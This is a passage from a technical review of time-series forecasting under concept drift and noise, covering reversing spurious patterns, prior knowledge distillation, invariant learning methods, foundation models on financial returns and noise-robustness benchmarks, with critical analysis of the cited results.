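The signal in the simulation comes from two technical indicators, which are formulas that traders apply to past prices. The simple moving average (SMA) is the mean of the most recent prices. The rate of change (ROC) is the latest price divided by an earlier one, minus 1. The signal is their sum,

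S = SMA(15, 30) + ROC(15),

where the numbers are lags in time steps. The paper does not define a moving average with two lags, but traders usually mean the 15-step average minus the 30-step average. The label is 1 if signal plus noise is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

In the stationary version, the noise is a fresh Gaussian draw multiplied by a noise level a, in training and test alike. In the non-stationary version, the noise depends on the 10th and 15th prices in the input window:

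training: Y = S + a[x(10) − x(15)]

test: Y = S + a[x(15) − x(10)].

With Gaussian noise, a plain deep network was the most accurate model and stayed accurate even when the noise was large. With the reversing pattern, its accuracy dropped quickly as *a* increased, until it failed completely, while the two networks with built-in indicators stayed stable. A further simulation combined both kinds of noise. The plain network was accurate at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the reversing part grew. The indicators on their own, with fixed lags, fluctuated widely. Fang and Lin show these results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the effect has to be derived from theory.

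### Why the errors double

Let the signal S and the pattern N be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and let r be the standard deviation of N divided by that of S. The training label is the sign of S + N and the test label is the sign of S − N. With enough data, a network learns S + N and makes no errors in the training period.

Now divide S and N by their own standard deviations and plot each window as a point in a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The rule "sign of S + N" cuts this plane in half along a straight line through the origin, and the perpendicular to that line makes an angle of arctan r with the S axis. For the test rule the angle is −arctan r, and for a predictor that uses only the signal it is zero. Two such rules disagree inside two opposite wedges, which contain a share θ/π of all points if the perpendiculars are an angle θ apart. After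 the reversal, therefore,

accuracy with signal and pattern = 1 − (2/π) arctan r

accuracy with signal only = 1 − (1/π) arctan r.

The signal-only rule lies exactly halfway between the old rule and the new one, so the network that learned the pattern makes twice as many errors as the signal-only rule for any value of r.

A milder change replaces the old pattern with an unrelated one of the same size. The network's accuracy is then 1 − (1/π) arccos(1/(1 + r²)), which never falls below 50%.

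| Ratio r | Signal only, in every period | Signal and pattern, in training | Signal and pattern, after reversal | Signal and pattern, after an unrelated pattern takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.8% | 100% | 29.5% | 56.4% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 100% | 15.6% | 51.9% |

On a validation set from the old regime at r = 1, the network that learned the pattern scores 100% and the one that ignored it scores 75%, so a developer who trusts validation will pick the network that is about to fail. Accuracy clearly below 50% is a useful symptom, because a network that had only lost its information would guess and score about 50%, so a lower score means the network learned a relation that has since reversed.

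Learning a temporary pattern can improve average accuracy even if the pattern sometimes reverses. Suppose that after deployment the pattern keeps its sign for a fraction p of the time and is reversed for the rest. A network that uses the pattern then has an average accuracy of 1 − (1 − p)(2/π) arctan r, which is higher than the signal-only predictor's whenever p is above one half. The size of the pattern affects how much accuracy the network gains or loses, but not this threshold.

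The independence assumption is reasonable for the simulation if the window contains 50 prices, the number of steps used in the tests on real data. The indicators then use only the last 30 prices, and in a random walk the move between the 10th and 15th prices is unrelated to later moves. The noise level a is not the same as r, because r also depends on how much the indicators and the price gap vary. The doubling is exact only if nothing else affects the label. If the label also contains Gaussian noise as large as the signal, the signal-only network's accuracy at r = 1 falls from 75% to 69.6%, while the other network's accuracy stays at 50%.

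### Building the indicators into the network

The remedy, which Fang and Lin call prior knowledge distillation, starts from indicators that traders already use. It has five steps.

1. A grid search on the training data chooses starting lags for each indicator. The criterion is the rank correlation between the indicator's values and later returns.
2. A small network learns to reproduce each indicator from the price window, with mean squared error as the loss. Strong regularisation, such as heavy dropout, prevents an accurate copy, while weak regularisation allows one but leads to overfitting later. Fang and Lin accepted the second problem and left it for the distillation step.
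3. A final layer combines the small networks' outputs into a forecast of up or down. Training this large network, the prior knowledge network (PKN), penalises wrong labels and also any departure of the indicator outputs from their starting values. The lags can therefore adapt, but at a cost.
4. A much smaller student network trains on the labels alone.
5. The large network and the student then train together. Each has a loss with one term for the true labels and another for the difference from the other network's predictions, a procedure called co-distillation.

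The student, called the prior knowledge distillation network (PKDN), is the model to deploy. It has a third of the large network's parameters, and testing took 129 microseconds, compared with 325 for the large network.

On real data, the models predicted the direction of the CSI300, an index of large Chinese shares. The table gives the mean and spread of the hit rate over the ten runs of 300 test samples. The LSTM is a recurrent network with a gated memory. The fixed indicators are the same formulas without further training.

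| Horizon | LSTM | Plain network | Fixed indicators | PKN | PKDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 58.0 ± 3.2% | 62.8 ± 3.7% | 49.5 ± 5.1% | 61.1 ± 2.2% | 58.7 ± 2.1% |
| 3 minutes | 54.1 ± 4.2% | 55.0 ± 8.2% | 49.4 ± 1.2% | 57.2 ± 1.6% | 53.3 ± 2.3% |
| 6 minutes | 52.1 ± 2.5% | 51.8 ± 3.1% | 48.7 ± 4.2% | 53.5 ± 4.1% | 58.5 ± 1.2% |
| 9 minutes | 46.6 ± 6.7% | 47.4 ± 6.4% | 51.9 ± 2.5% | 52.1 ± 5.5% | 56.4 ± 2.6% |
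| 12 minutes | 48.6 ± 8.2% | 49.3 ± 2.7% | 51.5 ± 3.9% | 51.0 ± 2.5% | 54.4 ± 3.5% |

The plain network was best at the one-minute horizon. At three minutes, the large undistilled network scored higher than the plain one, which the paper marks as the winner, and both beat the distilled network. From six minutes on, the distilled network led. Fang and Lin dismiss the short horizons because the index hardly moves in that time and trading fees would consume the profit. That is a fair point for a trader, but the paper reports hit rates at every horizon and no returns after fees.

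If the samples are independent, each ten-run average has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, much smaller than the distilled network's leads of 6.7, 9.0 and 5.1 points over the plain network. But if the samples start one minute apart, their outcomes overlap, and 300 samples contain only about 25 separate 12-minute outcomes. The standard error would then be about three points, and the lead at 12 minutes would no longer be convincing. The spread of 1.2 points at six minutes is also oddly small, since chance alone should produce a spread of roughly three points.

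These figures also do not establish that a pattern in the index reversed, although Fang and Lin conclude that the Chinese market behaves like their simulation. The plain network's lowest score, 47.4%, is within the range expected from guessing, given how much its scores varied across runs.

### What the simulation assumes

The reversal is concept drift in a feature that was reliable throughout training, so the plain network's failure does not indicate excess capacity. A linear model with two inputs, S and N, would learn the same rule and fail in the same way.

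A more serious problem is that the remedy was given the correct indicators and lags in advance. The simulated labels contain SMA(15, 30) and ROC(15), and the small networks learned SMA and ROC with starting lags of 15, 30 and 15. Of the other models compared, only the fixed indicators had this advantage. If a trader had believed that the move between the 10th and 15th prices was a signal, the same procedure would have built the reversing pattern into the network and protected it from correction.

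Fang and Lin partly tested wrong prior knowledge. They shifted the lags in the true signal but left the starting lags unchanged. The distilled network beat the fixed indicators at every setting, while the large network sometimes did worse than them. These results show that training can correct the lags of a suitable indicator, but they don't show what happens when the label does not depend on the indicator at all.

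It is also unclear which step provides the protection. The training labels include the temporary pattern, so the label term in the student's loss rewards learning that pattern. Only the term that pulls the student towards the large network's predictions counteracts this. The experiments compare the large network with the distilled one, but they do not remove the penalty for departing from the indicators or replace the indicators with irrelevant ones. A developer who adopts the method should run both controls.

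Prior knowledge can still be a good remedy if it comes from outside the data. A physical law or a known daily cycle gives a reason to expect a relation to last. A rule chosen because it correlated with returns in the training period may not last, because a temporary pattern can show the same correlation.

### Learning from several environments

Invariant learning divides the training data into environments, such as seasons or market phases, and favours relations that hold in all of them. It does not require a list of trusted indicators. A feature whose relation to the target differs between environments is called spurious or variant.

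Suppose the target is S + cN plus an unpredictable error, where the signal S and the noise N each have variance 1 and the coefficient c depends on the environment. A forecaster that predicts S + wN has a mean squared error (c − w)² above the unavoidable minimum. Let c be +1 in 80% of the training data and −1 in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data gives w = 0.6, with an additional error of 0.16 in the common environment and 2.56 in the rare one. The signal-only rule, with w = 0, has an additional error of 1 in both. Its average additional error on the training data is higher (1 versus 0.64), but if the rare environment becomes permanent, its additional error stays at 1, while that of the trained forecaster rises to 2.56.

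Several methods lead to the signal-only rule here. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the error in the worst environment. Risk extrapolation (V-REx) adds a penalty on the variance of the errors between environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes invariant risk minimisation (IRM) as a search for a representation of the inputs on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. IRM drops N because the best weight on N is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other.

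These methods differ when the pattern only weakens. If c is 1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, w = 0.6 gives an error of 0.16 in both, which satisfies both GroupDRO and V-REx. The pattern therefore stays in the model, and a later reversal to c = −1 adds an error of 2.56. IRM's condition still excludes the pattern, because the pattern's best weight differs between the two environments.

None of them would have helped in Fang and Lin's simulation, where the pattern has the same sign and strength throughout training. An invariance method can reject a relation only if the relation changes within the training data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) uses a simulation in which the probability that a spurious feature agrees with the label changes halfway through the training period, and time is a clue for inferring the environments.

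Changes in noise variance create a separate problem for V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between environments. Even a forecaster that predicts the signal exactly has a larger error in a noisy regime than in a quiet one. The network can reduce the resulting penalty by forecasting worse in the quiet regime. Errors therefore need to be scaled by the noise in each environment before they are compared.

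Finite data and computing time also limit what these methods can achieve. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant relation from a moderate number of samples, but no efficient algorithm can find it under a standard type of hardness assumption. For one class of shifts, they also derive a sample-size threshold that grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how different the environments are, so halving this difference quadruples the amount of data required.

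### Tests on time series

*Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) identifies two features of time series that break the usual assumptions of invariant learning. Important causes, such as a new epidemic, are missing from the inputs, and the environments have no labels.

The forecasting method FOIL handles unobserved causes by normalising the forecast and the target over each horizon before comparing them, on the assumption that such causes only shift and stretch the target. To infer the environments, it alternates between fitting a separate output layer to each environment's windows and reassigning each window to the environment whose layer predicts it best. A majority vote among neighbouring windows keeps the environments continuous in time. The shared network then trains with a penalty on differences in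 error between environments. On weekly records of influenza-like illness, the two inferred environments corresponded mainly to winter and summer, and the 2009 swine flu period fell mostly in the winter one.

FOIL had the lowest errors in the original comparison. But removing its normalised loss raised the errors more than removing the inferred environments, so the gain did not come mainly from invariance. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, from the same Georgia Tech group, reports a broader comparison with a Transformer called Crossformer. The table shows mean squared errors averaged over four horizons. The temperature data come from electrical transformers at two stations.

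| Method | Influenza-like illness | Exchange rates | Temperature, station 1 | Temperature, station 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| IRM | 2.248 | 0.846 | 0.201 | 0.878 |
| V-REx | 2.285 | 0.821 | 0.314 | 1.142 |
| Instance normalisation | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| IRM with instance normalisation | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.089 | 0.202 |
| FOIL | 0.735 | 0.497 | 0.081 | 0.206 |
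| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Instance normalisation alone was far better than either invariance method alone. Adding IRM to it changed the error by between −1.5% and +4.7%. These series mostly drift in level and scale, so they contain little of the reversal that invariant learning is meant to handle. ShifTS, the paper's own method, normalises the series, then looks for past or future stretches of the accompanying variables whose relation to the target is stable, and forecasts those stretches as an intermediate step. It reduced the error by 1% to 18% relative to instance normalisation.

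In road traffic data, environments can correspond to levels of congestion. *RiskTraf* (Wang and Liu, 2026) forecasts vehicle counts from past counts, speed and occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the detector. These variables are related differently on free-flowing and congested roads. Wang and Liu froze a trained forecaster and added a small correction network. They sorted the training windows into four groups, from free-flowing to congested, and penalised differences in error between the groups, with additional penalties if the error was higher in heavier traffic.

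The correction lowered the mean absolute error for all twelve forecasters on all four Californian datasets, by 3% to 6% for the strongest forecaster. The size of the reduction depended heavily on the choice of groups. For a graph-based forecaster in one district, the error was 19.65 without the correction, 17.43 with it, and 19.52 with it when the grouping ignored speed and occupancy. The training data include both free-flowing and congested traffic, so these results are little evidence of how well the correction works when a relation reverses for the first time after deployment.

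Outside time series, invariant learning also has a mixed record. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites several benchmarks on which well-tuned ordinary training was hard to beat, and *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that IRM has generalised poorly in theory and in experiments. A developer who tries invariant learning should first check that the suspected relation changes at least once in the training history, then compare the result with ordinary training plus normalisation.

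### Pretrained models on financial returns

Tests on financial returns give little evidence that time-series foundation models learn which patterns last, even though they are trained on thousands of series from many fields. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) tested such models on next-day returns of American shares from 2001 to 2023. It compared the models unchanged, after further training on financial data (fine-tuning), and with the same architecture trained from scratch on financial data alone.

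Given the past five days of data, the unchanged large version of Amazon's Chronos model had a squared error 47% higher than a constant forecast of zero. Given 512 days, its error was 1.4% higher. The error of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, was within 0.03% of the zero forecast's when it was given 512 days.

The study also ranked shares each day by their forecasts, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. It measured the result by the annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, before trading costs.

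| Model | Sharpe ratio, 5 past days | Sharpe ratio, 512 past days |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, unchanged | −3.99 | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on returns | −0.07 | 5.42 |
| CatBoost | 5.70 | 6.39 |

A ratio of −3.99 is too far below zero to come from guessing. The study interprets such rankings as informative but inverted, because the model seems to extrapolate recent moves while daily share returns tend to reverse. This resembles the right-hand side of the arctan calculation, where a network is reliably wrong because a relation has the opposite sign from the one it learned. Here, though, the sign changed between the pretraining data and the share market, not between two periods of one series. Flipping the forecasts would have made money only for someone who knew the sign in advance.

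Fine-tuning removed most of the inverted ranking, along with the useful ranking at 512 days. Training from scratch worked much better, even though that model had about 46 million parameters and the unchanged one had 710 million. Adding synthetic series to the financial training data helped about as much as adding company characteristics, so financial content was not the only thing that mattered. The high Sharpe ratios came mainly from small companies, and every model in the study's cost tables lost money with trading costs of 0.4%, so the ratios do not represent profits that an investor could collect.

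In other tests, pretrained models had almost no advantage. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) compared them with networks trained on each of five American shares. The pretrained models won eight of ten tasks, but only two results were significantly better than a random-walk forecast. *FinCast* (2025) reports a 20% lower squared error for a model pretrained on financial data than for general pretrained models, but this does not show that any of them beats a no-change forecast.

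Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, used that stricter benchmark on two American index futures. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the final test data, then tested five pretrained models with four forms of input at four horizons from 5 to 120 minutes in both markets. None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast. Rescaling the inputs changed the size of the forecasts but gave them no skill.

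Upadhyay tested whether the models could detect a pattern by planting one in artificial data. The data kept the real sizes of the price moves but replaced their directions with a sequence that repeated the previous direction more often than chance. When the pattern was strong, the models recovered part of it at five minutes and less at 30 minutes. When the probability of repetition was 55% or lower, even a forecaster that used the true rule could not pass the detection test, so the study cannot rule out weak patterns in the real returns.

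## How to measure the loss of accuracy as noise grows

Upadhyay planted a pattern of known strength in artificial data to test whether a forecaster could detect it. A noise sweep instead keeps the signal fixed, adds noise at a series of known levels and repeats the same evaluation at each level. This produces a curve of error against signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A sweep that also varies the training noise can separate unavoidable error from error caused by training on noise unlike that in the test data.

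### Building the sweep

1. Choose the noise type. Independent Gaussian noise is the usual start, but the expected faults may call for spikes, slow drift or noise that grows with the reading.
2. Set the level. The noise variance is the signal variance divided by 10^(SNR/10). In the running example, with a signal variance of 9, this gives 0.9 at 10 dB, 9 at 0 dB and 90 at −10 dB.
3. Decide what to corrupt. Noise in the inputs alone imitates a worse sensor, noise in the training targets alone imitates worse labels, and noise in both imitates a noisier series.
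4. Train one model at each level, then test every model at every level.
5. Score a few simple reference forecasts on the same test windows.
6. Repeat everything with new starting weights, new noise and several time-ordered splits of the history. Give all models the same noise draws, so that none of them wins by getting an easier one.

Step 4 produces a grid. A small example uses the one-weight predictor with a signal variance of 1 and noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 10. The best weights for these noise variances are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, and the table lists their squared errors against the signal.

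| Trained at | Tested at 10 dB | Tested at 0 dB | Tested at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.09 | 0.83 | 8.27 |
| 0 dB | 0.28 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| −10 dB | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Always the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the diagonal, the noise is the same in training and testing, and no other weight would give a lower error. Subtracting the diagonal cell from another cell in the same column gives the extra error caused by the mismatch. When tested at −10 dB, the model trained at 10 dB has an error of 8.27, of which 7.36 comes from the mismatch.

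Three reference forecasts help to interpret such a grid. The oracle, the best possible predictor given knowledge of how the data arise, shows the lowest achievable error. A model that does no better than predicting the mean is useless. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the reading from one cycle earlier, including its noise. For a repeating signal with independent noise, its squared error against the signal is therefore the noise variance, while that of the mean is the signal variance. The seasonal naive forecast thus beats the mean only when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 0 dB.

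Some benchmarks divide each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast. On noisy series, this makes models that predict values close to the mean look better than they are. On pure Gaussian noise, for example, always predicting the mean gives an average absolute error 29% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, although there is no pattern to predict.

*SynTSBench* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes reference forecasts in some of its tests on artificial series. On one simple autoregressive series, the classical ARIMA method had a squared error of 6.09 and the best neural network 6.47. Always predicting the mean gave an error of 8.71, and repeating the last value gave 9.24. The neural network N-HiTS did worse than both, with an error of 9.96.

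### Two scores for one forecast

An artificial series allows two scores. One compares the forecast with the future readings, noise included, and the other compares it with the clean signal. If the noise in the target is independent of the forecast,

error against readings = error against signal + noise variance.

When the noise variance is 0.25, a model with an error of 0.31 against the readings has an error of 0.06 against the signal. A second model with twice that signal error, 0.12, would score 0.37 against the readings, only 19% worse than the first. If the noise variance rises to 1 and neither model's forecasts get worse, the scores against the readings become 1.06 and 1.12, and the difference shrinks to 6%. Error against the readings rises with the noise even for a perfect forecaster, so a rise in error shows that the forecasts have deteriorated only if it is measured against the signal.

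Scoring against the signal directly is also more precise than subtracting the noise variance afterwards. With subtraction, random variation in the noise over 300 independent test readings would typically shift the estimate of 0.06 by about 0.025.

When the noise is correlated over time, a forecaster's mean squared error against the noisy readings may not equal its error against the true signal plus the noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 and consecutive noise values have a correlation of 0.9. A forecaster that predicts the signal exactly has an error of 0 against the signal and 0.25 against the next reading. Another forecaster adds 0.9 times the latest noise value to the same forecast. Its error against the reading falls to about 0.05, but its error against the signal rises to about 0.20, so the two scores rank the forecasters in opposite orders. An electricity supplier that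 must meet actual demand should measure error against the readings, while an engineer who needs the true temperature from a poor sensor should measure it against the signal.

Real series come without a clean signal, but a developer can still run a partial sweep by adding known noise to the inputs alone and scoring the forecasts against the original future readings. The noise already in those readings adds the same amount to every score, so subtracting two scores cancels it but dividing them does not. For example, if the error rises from 0.31 to 0.43 and that noise accounts for 0.25 of each score, the signal error has tripled from 0.06 to 0.18. The difference between the scores gives the full increase of 0.12, while their ratio of 1.39 understates the growth.

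### When training includes the same noise

Tan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a clean artificial series at five levels, from 30 dB down to −10 dB, and trained fifteen models on each version. Each model took 96 values as input and predicted the next 96. The oracle's forecast is the signal itself, so its signal error is zero. Their noise charts show twelve of the models, and the table gives squared errors for seven.

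| Model | Signal, no noise | Signal, 20 dB | Signal, 10 dB | Signal, 0 dB | Signal, −10 dB | Readings, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.005 |
| TimesNet (convolutional) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 1.033 |
| PaiFilter (frequency filter) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 1.038 |
| iTransformer (Transformer) | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 1.051 |
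| DLinear (linear) | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 1.063 |
| PatchTST (Transformer) | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 1.086 |
| Autoformer (Transformer) | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.215 | 0.260 | 0.065 | 1.070 |
| N-HiTS (layered perceptrons) | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 1.222 | 2.199 |

At −10 dB, fourteen of the fifteen models score between 1.03 and 1.09 when error is measured against the noisy readings, so they look nearly equal. When error is measured against the underlying signal, the worst of the fourteen has more than three times the error of the best.

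N-HiTS is almost perfect on clean data but by far the worst under heavy noise. Its error against the readings is about twice the oracle's, as Andreoletti's analysis predicts for a rule that copies old noise into its forecasts. Tan and colleagues also attribute its failure to overfitting the noise.

The units probably change between noise levels, so Autoformer's lower error under ten times stronger noise may not mean that the model improved. The oracle's error against the readings equals the noise variance, so it should grow tenfold with every 10 dB drop in signal-to-noise ratio. It rises about that much from 20 dB (0.013) to 10 dB (0.127), but then reaches only 0.589 at 0 dB and 1.005 at −10 dB. Rescaling each noisy series to a standard variance produces this pattern, because stronger noise then takes up a larger share of a fixed total variance.

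Dividing each signal error by the variance of the signal in the same units (about 0.59 at 0 dB and 0.10 at −10 dB) undoes the rescaling. Forecasting the mean then gives an error of about 100%. From 0 dB to −10 dB, Autoformer's error rises from 44% to 65%, TimesNet's from 3% to 25%, PatchTST's from 8% to 82%, and N-HiTS's from 150% to more than 1,200%. At −10 dB, TimesNet still recovers most of the signal, while PatchTST is only slightly better than forecasting the mean.

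Tan and colleagues conclude that Transformers lose the most accuracy as noise grows. PatchTST fits that conclusion, but iTransformer beat the linear model at −10 dB, and N-HiTS is not a Transformer. They report no error bars, arguing that the underlying patterns are deterministic. But the noise and the starting weights are random, so the small gap between TimesNet and PaiFilter may be due to chance.

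In the same benchmark, PaiFilter, TimesNet and a few similar models led under uniform, Laplace and Student's t noise. Two further tests used Lévy-stable noise. Its tails are so heavy that its theoretical variance is infinite, so no SNR describes it properly. Squared error is also a poor score here because a few huge values dominate it. In the more extreme of the two tests, four models tie at a squared error of 0.0099, but their mean absolute errors range from 0.0235 to 0.0270.

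Results with outliers need similar care. The error of the TSMixer network rose from 0.028 to 0.205 when a tenth of the points were outliers. The TimeKAN network seemed to do better with 5% outliers than with none, with errors of 0.014 and 0.021 respectively. Outliers are unlikely to make a series easier to predict, so rescaling is again the more plausible cause.

In *Benchmarking M-LTSF*, Janssen, Schaller and Rosenhahn (2025) ran a larger test on multivariate data. Each artificial data set had 800 related series of 35,040 hourly values. They trained four models on the noisy data, then gave them noisy test inputs and scored their forecasts against the clean signal. The noise was white, Brownian, impulsive, or proportional to the trend or the seasonal pattern, at SNRs from 30 dB to 0 dB. They ran each setting nine times, combining three sets of starting weights with three versions of the data.

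White noise as powerful as the signal raised the error of S-Mamba, a state-space model, by 0.60 on sawtooth waves. Even without noise, the average error was about 0.58 higher on signals whose cycles could be longer than the look-back window than on the easiest signals. A developer should therefore check that the window covers a full cycle before attributing the error to noise.

An increase of 0.60 is hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include a forecast of the mean as a baseline. At 0 dB, the signal makes up half the variance of the standardised series, so a mean forecast would have an error of about 0.5 if the clean target keeps that scale and about 1 if it returns to unit variance. S-Mamba would be worse than this baseline in the first case and somewhat better in the second.

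At 0 dB, Brownian noise reduced the accuracy of all four models the most. This noise is a running sum of random steps, so it drifts far over four years but changes little within a few days. After the benchmark scales it to half the total variance, its expected squared change over the 96-hour horizon is only about 0.008. A model trained on noisy readings learns to carry the current level forward, which predicts the next readings well but not the clean signal. The poor result therefore comes largely from scoring the forecasts against the clean signal, and the same forecasts could score well against the noisy readings.

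S-Mamba was more sensitive to noise proportional to the trend, and iTransformer to noise proportional to the seasonal pattern, so a single ranking for robustness to noise would hide this difference.

### When the noise is new to the model

In *TimeSynth*, Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models on clean signals and tested them at 40, 30 and 20 dB, which fills only the top row of a mismatch grid. They generated three families of waves, with parameters fitted to pulse and heart recordings. One family had a drifting amplitude and trend, and the other two had irregular timing. The models read 50 steps and predicted 100. They measured the size of the error and whether the forecast had the right frequency and phase (position within the cycle).

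Noise harmed the phase of the drifting waves most and affected the other two families comparatively little. The accuracy of the linear models hardly changed, but only because it was already poor. On clean signals, the plain linear model had an average phase error of 55.0, compared with 6.6 for the best convolutional network, and the linear model's forecasts tended to collapse to a simple oscillation.

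This test covers only mild noise, since at 20 dB the noise has 1% of the signal's variance. Even at this level, measuring error against noisy readings instead of the clean signal would make small differences between good models hard to see. For a sine wave of amplitude 1, a perfect forecast has a mean absolute error of about 0.056 against noisy readings, which is five times the best network's average error on clean signals. Haque and colleagues warn that stronger noise could cause severe losses of accuracy in all three families.

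Time-series foundation models have usually seen many kinds of noise in pretraining, though not necessarily the kind used in a given test. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared their own model with Amazon's Chronos-2 and with Moirai 2 on 97 combinations of data set and horizon from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. They added noise only to the input history, not to the future values. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to a full predicted distribution and is lower for better forecasts.

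At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, errors rose by more than 50% for the established models Chronos-2 and Moirai 2, and by about 31% for EIDOS. With random spikes, errors more than doubled for the two established models and rose by about 70% for EIDOS.

The spikes had much more power than the Gaussian noise, so the results don't establish that spikes are worse at equal power. The strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation 0.8 times that of the input series, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 dB. The strongest spikes affected a fifth of all readings and had a height of eight standard deviations, which gives a ratio of about −11 dB, or twenty times the Gaussian noise power. Even the mildest spike setting had five times the power of the strongest Gaussian one. Researchers who want to compare noise types should match their power first.

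A model whose error rises by a smaller percentage is not necessarily more accurate under noise, because the models can start from different errors on clean inputs. EIDOS had a clean error of 0.547 relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so a 31% rise takes it to about 0.72. Chronos-2 had a lower clean error. If that error were 0.48, a 50% rise would also take it to 0.72.

EIDOS learns to predict both future values and its own internal summary of the future, and Zhou and colleagues credit the internal prediction task for its stability. The three models also differ in size, architecture and training data. The ablations compare the full version with variants that lack the internal prediction task, using clean inputs, and the full version's error is about 2% lower. Repeating this comparison with noisy inputs would test the explanation more directly.

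### Faults that look like a new regime

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, argue that real faults have a shape, which independent random noise cannot imitate. They tested 21 models on six data sets of electricity, equipment temperature and weather. The models read 336 values and predicted 96. Each test altered the input history in a stretch that a scoring formula rated as important for the forecast, but kept the original future as the target. There were four kinds of fault, each at five levels of severity:

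- a brief event such as a spike, with distorted timing;
- a group of variables that stop moving together in their usual way;
- a switch to a new trend, cycle and noise size, with readings missing around the switch;
- a faulty sensor whose errors spread to other variables.

Spikes and broken co-movement raised the median error by at most 18% for every model. The false switch raised it by 9% for an LSTM, about 25,000% for DLinear and 87,000% for TimesFM, a foundation model from Google. Sensor errors that spread raised it by 8% for the LSTM, 1,800% for DLinear and 10,200% for TimesFM.

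Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.54 between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and conclude that the most accurate models tend to be the most fragile. Their robustness measure, the percentage rise in error, exaggerates this tendency because dividing by the clean error penalizes accurate models. The measure is also a median over all faults, half of which hardly harmed any model, so it barely reflects the damage from the worst faults. By this measure, repeating the last value is the fourth most robust method, although its average error on faulted inputs ranks eighteenth of 21.

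Ranking the 21 models by their average error on faulted inputs instead gives a correlation with clean accuracy of about +0.05. Clean accuracy therefore predicted almost nothing about accuracy under these faults, which is a weaker finding than the reported tendency for accurate models to be fragile. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, had the fourth-lowest error on faulted data. TimesFM, which ranked second on clean data and twentieth on faulted data, is the best example of the reported tendency.

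The size of the faults also matters. Repeating the last value gave an average squared error of 1.24 on clean inputs and 129.5 on faulted ones, so the faults put the last reading about ten times as far from the future values as usual. A linear model carries this error into its forecast in proportion to its weights. An LSTM's internal values have fixed upper and lower limits, which may explain why its forecasts barely moved.

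In the false switch, the input shows a new regime while the target continues the old one, so a model does well by ignoring the change. If the change were real, that model would fail and one that follows recent data would do better. The results therefore show which models rely on recent inputs. Whether this reliance is a weakness depends on how often sudden changes in the readings are faults.

### Reconciling the results

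The five tests seem to disagree about how much noise harms a forecaster, but they corrupted different things.

| Test | Noise in training | Corruption in the test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Same type and level | Gaussian noise down to −10 dB | Most models keep part of the signal, one copies the noise |
| Janssen and colleagues | Same type and level | Five noise types down to 0 dB | Slow drift is worst when the clean signal is the target |
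| Haque and colleagues | None | Gaussian noise down to 20 dB | Drifting waves lose phase, others change little |
| Zhou and colleagues | Varied pretraining data | Gaussian noise or spikes in the inputs | Errors rise by 31% to more than 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original data sets or pretraining data | Large structured faults in the inputs | Some errors rise several hundredfold |

A model trained with the noise can learn how far to discount its inputs. In Tan and colleagues' test, where the training data had the same noise, DLinear's signal error at −10 dB stayed below the error from always predicting the mean. In Zhao and colleagues' test, its average error on faulted inputs was almost 120 times its error on clean inputs. The tests differ in both the size of the corruption and the training data, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it shows that a result from one setting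 does not carry over to the other.

A complete mismatch grid would separate them by holding the test noise fixed while varying the training noise, but none of the five tests includes one.

### When a flat forecast is right

As noise grows, the forecast with the lowest squared error gets flatter. At −10 dB, the best weight in the one-weight example is 0.09, so the forecast changes by less than a tenth as much as the reading. Andreoletti's study of forecast collapse covers the extreme case, in which prices are a martingale and the best forecast is exactly flat.

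Tan and colleagues also found that no network beat a flat-line forecast on either a random walk or white noise. On the random walk, repeating the last value gave a squared error of 5.38 at a horizon of ten steps, while the fifteen networks' errors ranged from 5.51 to 84.5. On white noise, predicting the mean gave an error of 0.986, and the best network's error was 0.988.

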